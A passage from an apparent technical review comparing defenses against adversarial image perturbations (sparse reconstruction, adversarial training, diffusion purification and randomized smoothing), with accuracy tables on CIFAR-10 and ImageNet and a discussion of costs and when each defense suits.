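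A majority vote over many purified copies restored part of the robustness. Kassis and colleagues then defeated the vote with smooth perturbations that spread over many neighboring pixels, reducing accuracy to about zero. Their attack limits how visible the change is rather than its norm, so this result is not directly comparable with accuracies measured under a norm bound of 8/255.

Newer purifiers, including TARO, have better reported results against informed attacks. But Wesego and Rooshenas warn that a purifier with an optimization loop can seem far more robust than it is if the attack does not differentiate through the whole loop. The warning also applies to the STL.

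### Results at matching limits

The next table shows accuracy under informed attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The three WideResNet-28-10 rows come from Lee and Kim, whose own purifier applies DiffPure's procedure eight times with increasing noise.

| Defense | Network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best on RobustBench | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
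| Adversarial training, 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | WideResNet-28-10 | 90.2% | 55.8% |
| DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| Bakiskan and colleagues' sparse front end | ResNet-32 | 85.5% | 37.3% |

The STL's 38% to 42% at nearly the same limit is missing because those tests may have included adversarial training.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) adds ImageNet results for image compression, which resembles sparse reconstruction because it also keeps only part of the information in an image. The limit in this table is 4/255.

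| Defense | Network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best in RobustBench's list | Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| Adversarial training, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 63.9% | 39.1% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | ResNet-50 | 70.7% | 42.2% |
| DiffPure | ResNet-50 | 71.5% | 38.7% |
| Learned compression (CRDR), realistic setting | ResNet-50 | – | 34.5% |
| Learned compression (CRDR), plain setting | ResNet-50 | – | 16.3% |
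| JPEG | ResNet-50 | – | 5.2% |

With the same network, purification roughly matches adversarial training on ImageNet and keeps more clean accuracy. But Lee and Kim used only 20 attack steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, and ran their tests before the corrections by Kassis and colleagues, so the purifiers' figures are probably too high. The STL's 1% under BPDA is not in the table because its perturbation limit is unclear.

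Räber and colleagues found that compression resists attacks better when it adds plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree that weren't in the original image. They argue that realistic images are inherently harder to attack, but they used only 10 attack steps by default, so a stronger attack may narrow the gap. The STL blurs fine texture and adds none, so it is more like compression without added texture.

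### What randomized smoothing certifies

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has probability at least $p>\tfrac12$, no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.32. The number of copies also limits it. Even if 10,000 copies all receive the same label, they show with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80.

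*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that ordinary smoothing could certify MNIST handwritten digits at a larger radius when it used more noise. With $\sigma=0.25$, it certified the correct label for 69.0% of images at radius 0.75 and for none at radius 1. With $\sigma=0.5$, it certified 70.6% at radius 1.

*Beyond Classification* (2025) describes diffusion denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy of the input before an unmodified classifier labels it. In the MNIST test with $\sigma=0.25$, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 69.0% to 90.2%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the method to ImageNet with a classifier that has 88.6% clean accuracy. It reports that extra denoising steps add their own randomness and lower clean accuracy.

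These certificates cover much smaller perturbations than the L-infinity limits in the tables allow, so certified accuracies cannot go in the same tables. Those limits allow L2 lengths of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

The STL could serve as the denoiser, since the proof holds for any classifier, including one that runs a solver on its input first. But 10,000 solver runs at a tenth of a second each would take about 17 minutes per image. CSC also removes Gaussian noise poorly, so it would probably give smaller certified radii than a diffusion model.

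### Costs and assumptions

| | Sparse reconstruction (STL) | Adversarial training | Diffusion purification | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers it resists | Those who ignore the defense | Informed ones, mainly within the limit used in training | Informed ones in part, fewer if they can resubmit | Any, within the certified L2 radius |
| Clean accuracy lost, ImageNet with ResNet-50 | 4 points | 12.5 points | About 5 points | Depends on the noise level |
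| Extra work per image | One run of the solver | None | Up to thousands of runs of a large network | Thousands of classifications |
| Training | Filters, and preferably the classifier | The classifier, on attacks | A diffusion model only | The classifier on noisy images, or a denoiser |
| Guarantee | None with a deep classifier | Usually none | None without smoothing | Yes, with a small chance of error |

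The losses in clean accuracy come from separate experiments, and Lee and Kim's estimate for diffusion purification is based on about 500 images, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

Adversarial training adds nearly all its extra computation during training. With ten PGD steps per image, each pass through the data takes about eleven times the usual computation. Diffusion purification adds most of its computation at inference. Lee and Kim's purifier for CIFAR-10 uses 470 denoising steps and averages ten runs, which makes 4,700 network evaluations per image. Fewer steps may be enough with the right sampler. *ADBM* (2024) found that using fewer denoising steps significantly reduced robustness with DDPM, which adds new noise at each step, but not with DDIM, which doesn't.

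### When to use sparse reconstruction

Sparse reconstruction is a poor choice against attackers who know it is being used, especially on large photographs. Adversarial training is much stronger in these cases and adds no computation when the model classifies an image. Applications that need guaranteed robustness should use randomized smoothing.

The STL is useful against attackers who don't know about it, and it doesn't require an image generator or training on attacks. Its protection may disappear once attackers learn of it, as happened to two other simple defenses in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026). On web-shop pages, an informed attack cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. The paper's own purifier had 87.5% accuracy against uninformed attackers, so a defender who can run a diffusion model may do better with one even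 against such attackers.

Sparse coding might also help against random corruption, and SDNet's gains on noisy images are the best evidence for this. But training on varied distortions is a strong alternative. Croce and colleagues list 73.5% accuracy over all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C for an ordinary wide ResNet and 88.8% for another trained with AugMix, which mixes random distortions into the training images. Sparse coding is more attractive when the noise is stronger than anything in the training data, or when the defender can't retrain the classifier.

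The remaining option is to put a sparse layer in front of an adversarially trained classifier. LCANets improved on adversarial training this way, but similar additions have mostly performed poorly. The table shows three that RobustBench lists and one that Lee and Kim tested, all on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. MeanSparse makes a network's internal features sparser, and SODEF adds a block designed to settle into stable states.

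| Addition | Network alone | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the best network | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| SODEF | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| Diffusion purification, 100 noise steps | 69.0% | – | 58.2% |

Each of the first three additions improved robustness under AutoAttack but reduced it under a stronger attack. Diffusion purification lowered accuracy by 11 points, perhaps because the classifier had never trained on purified images. A defender should therefore keep a sparse layer only if it improves robustness in the matched comparison described in the previous section.
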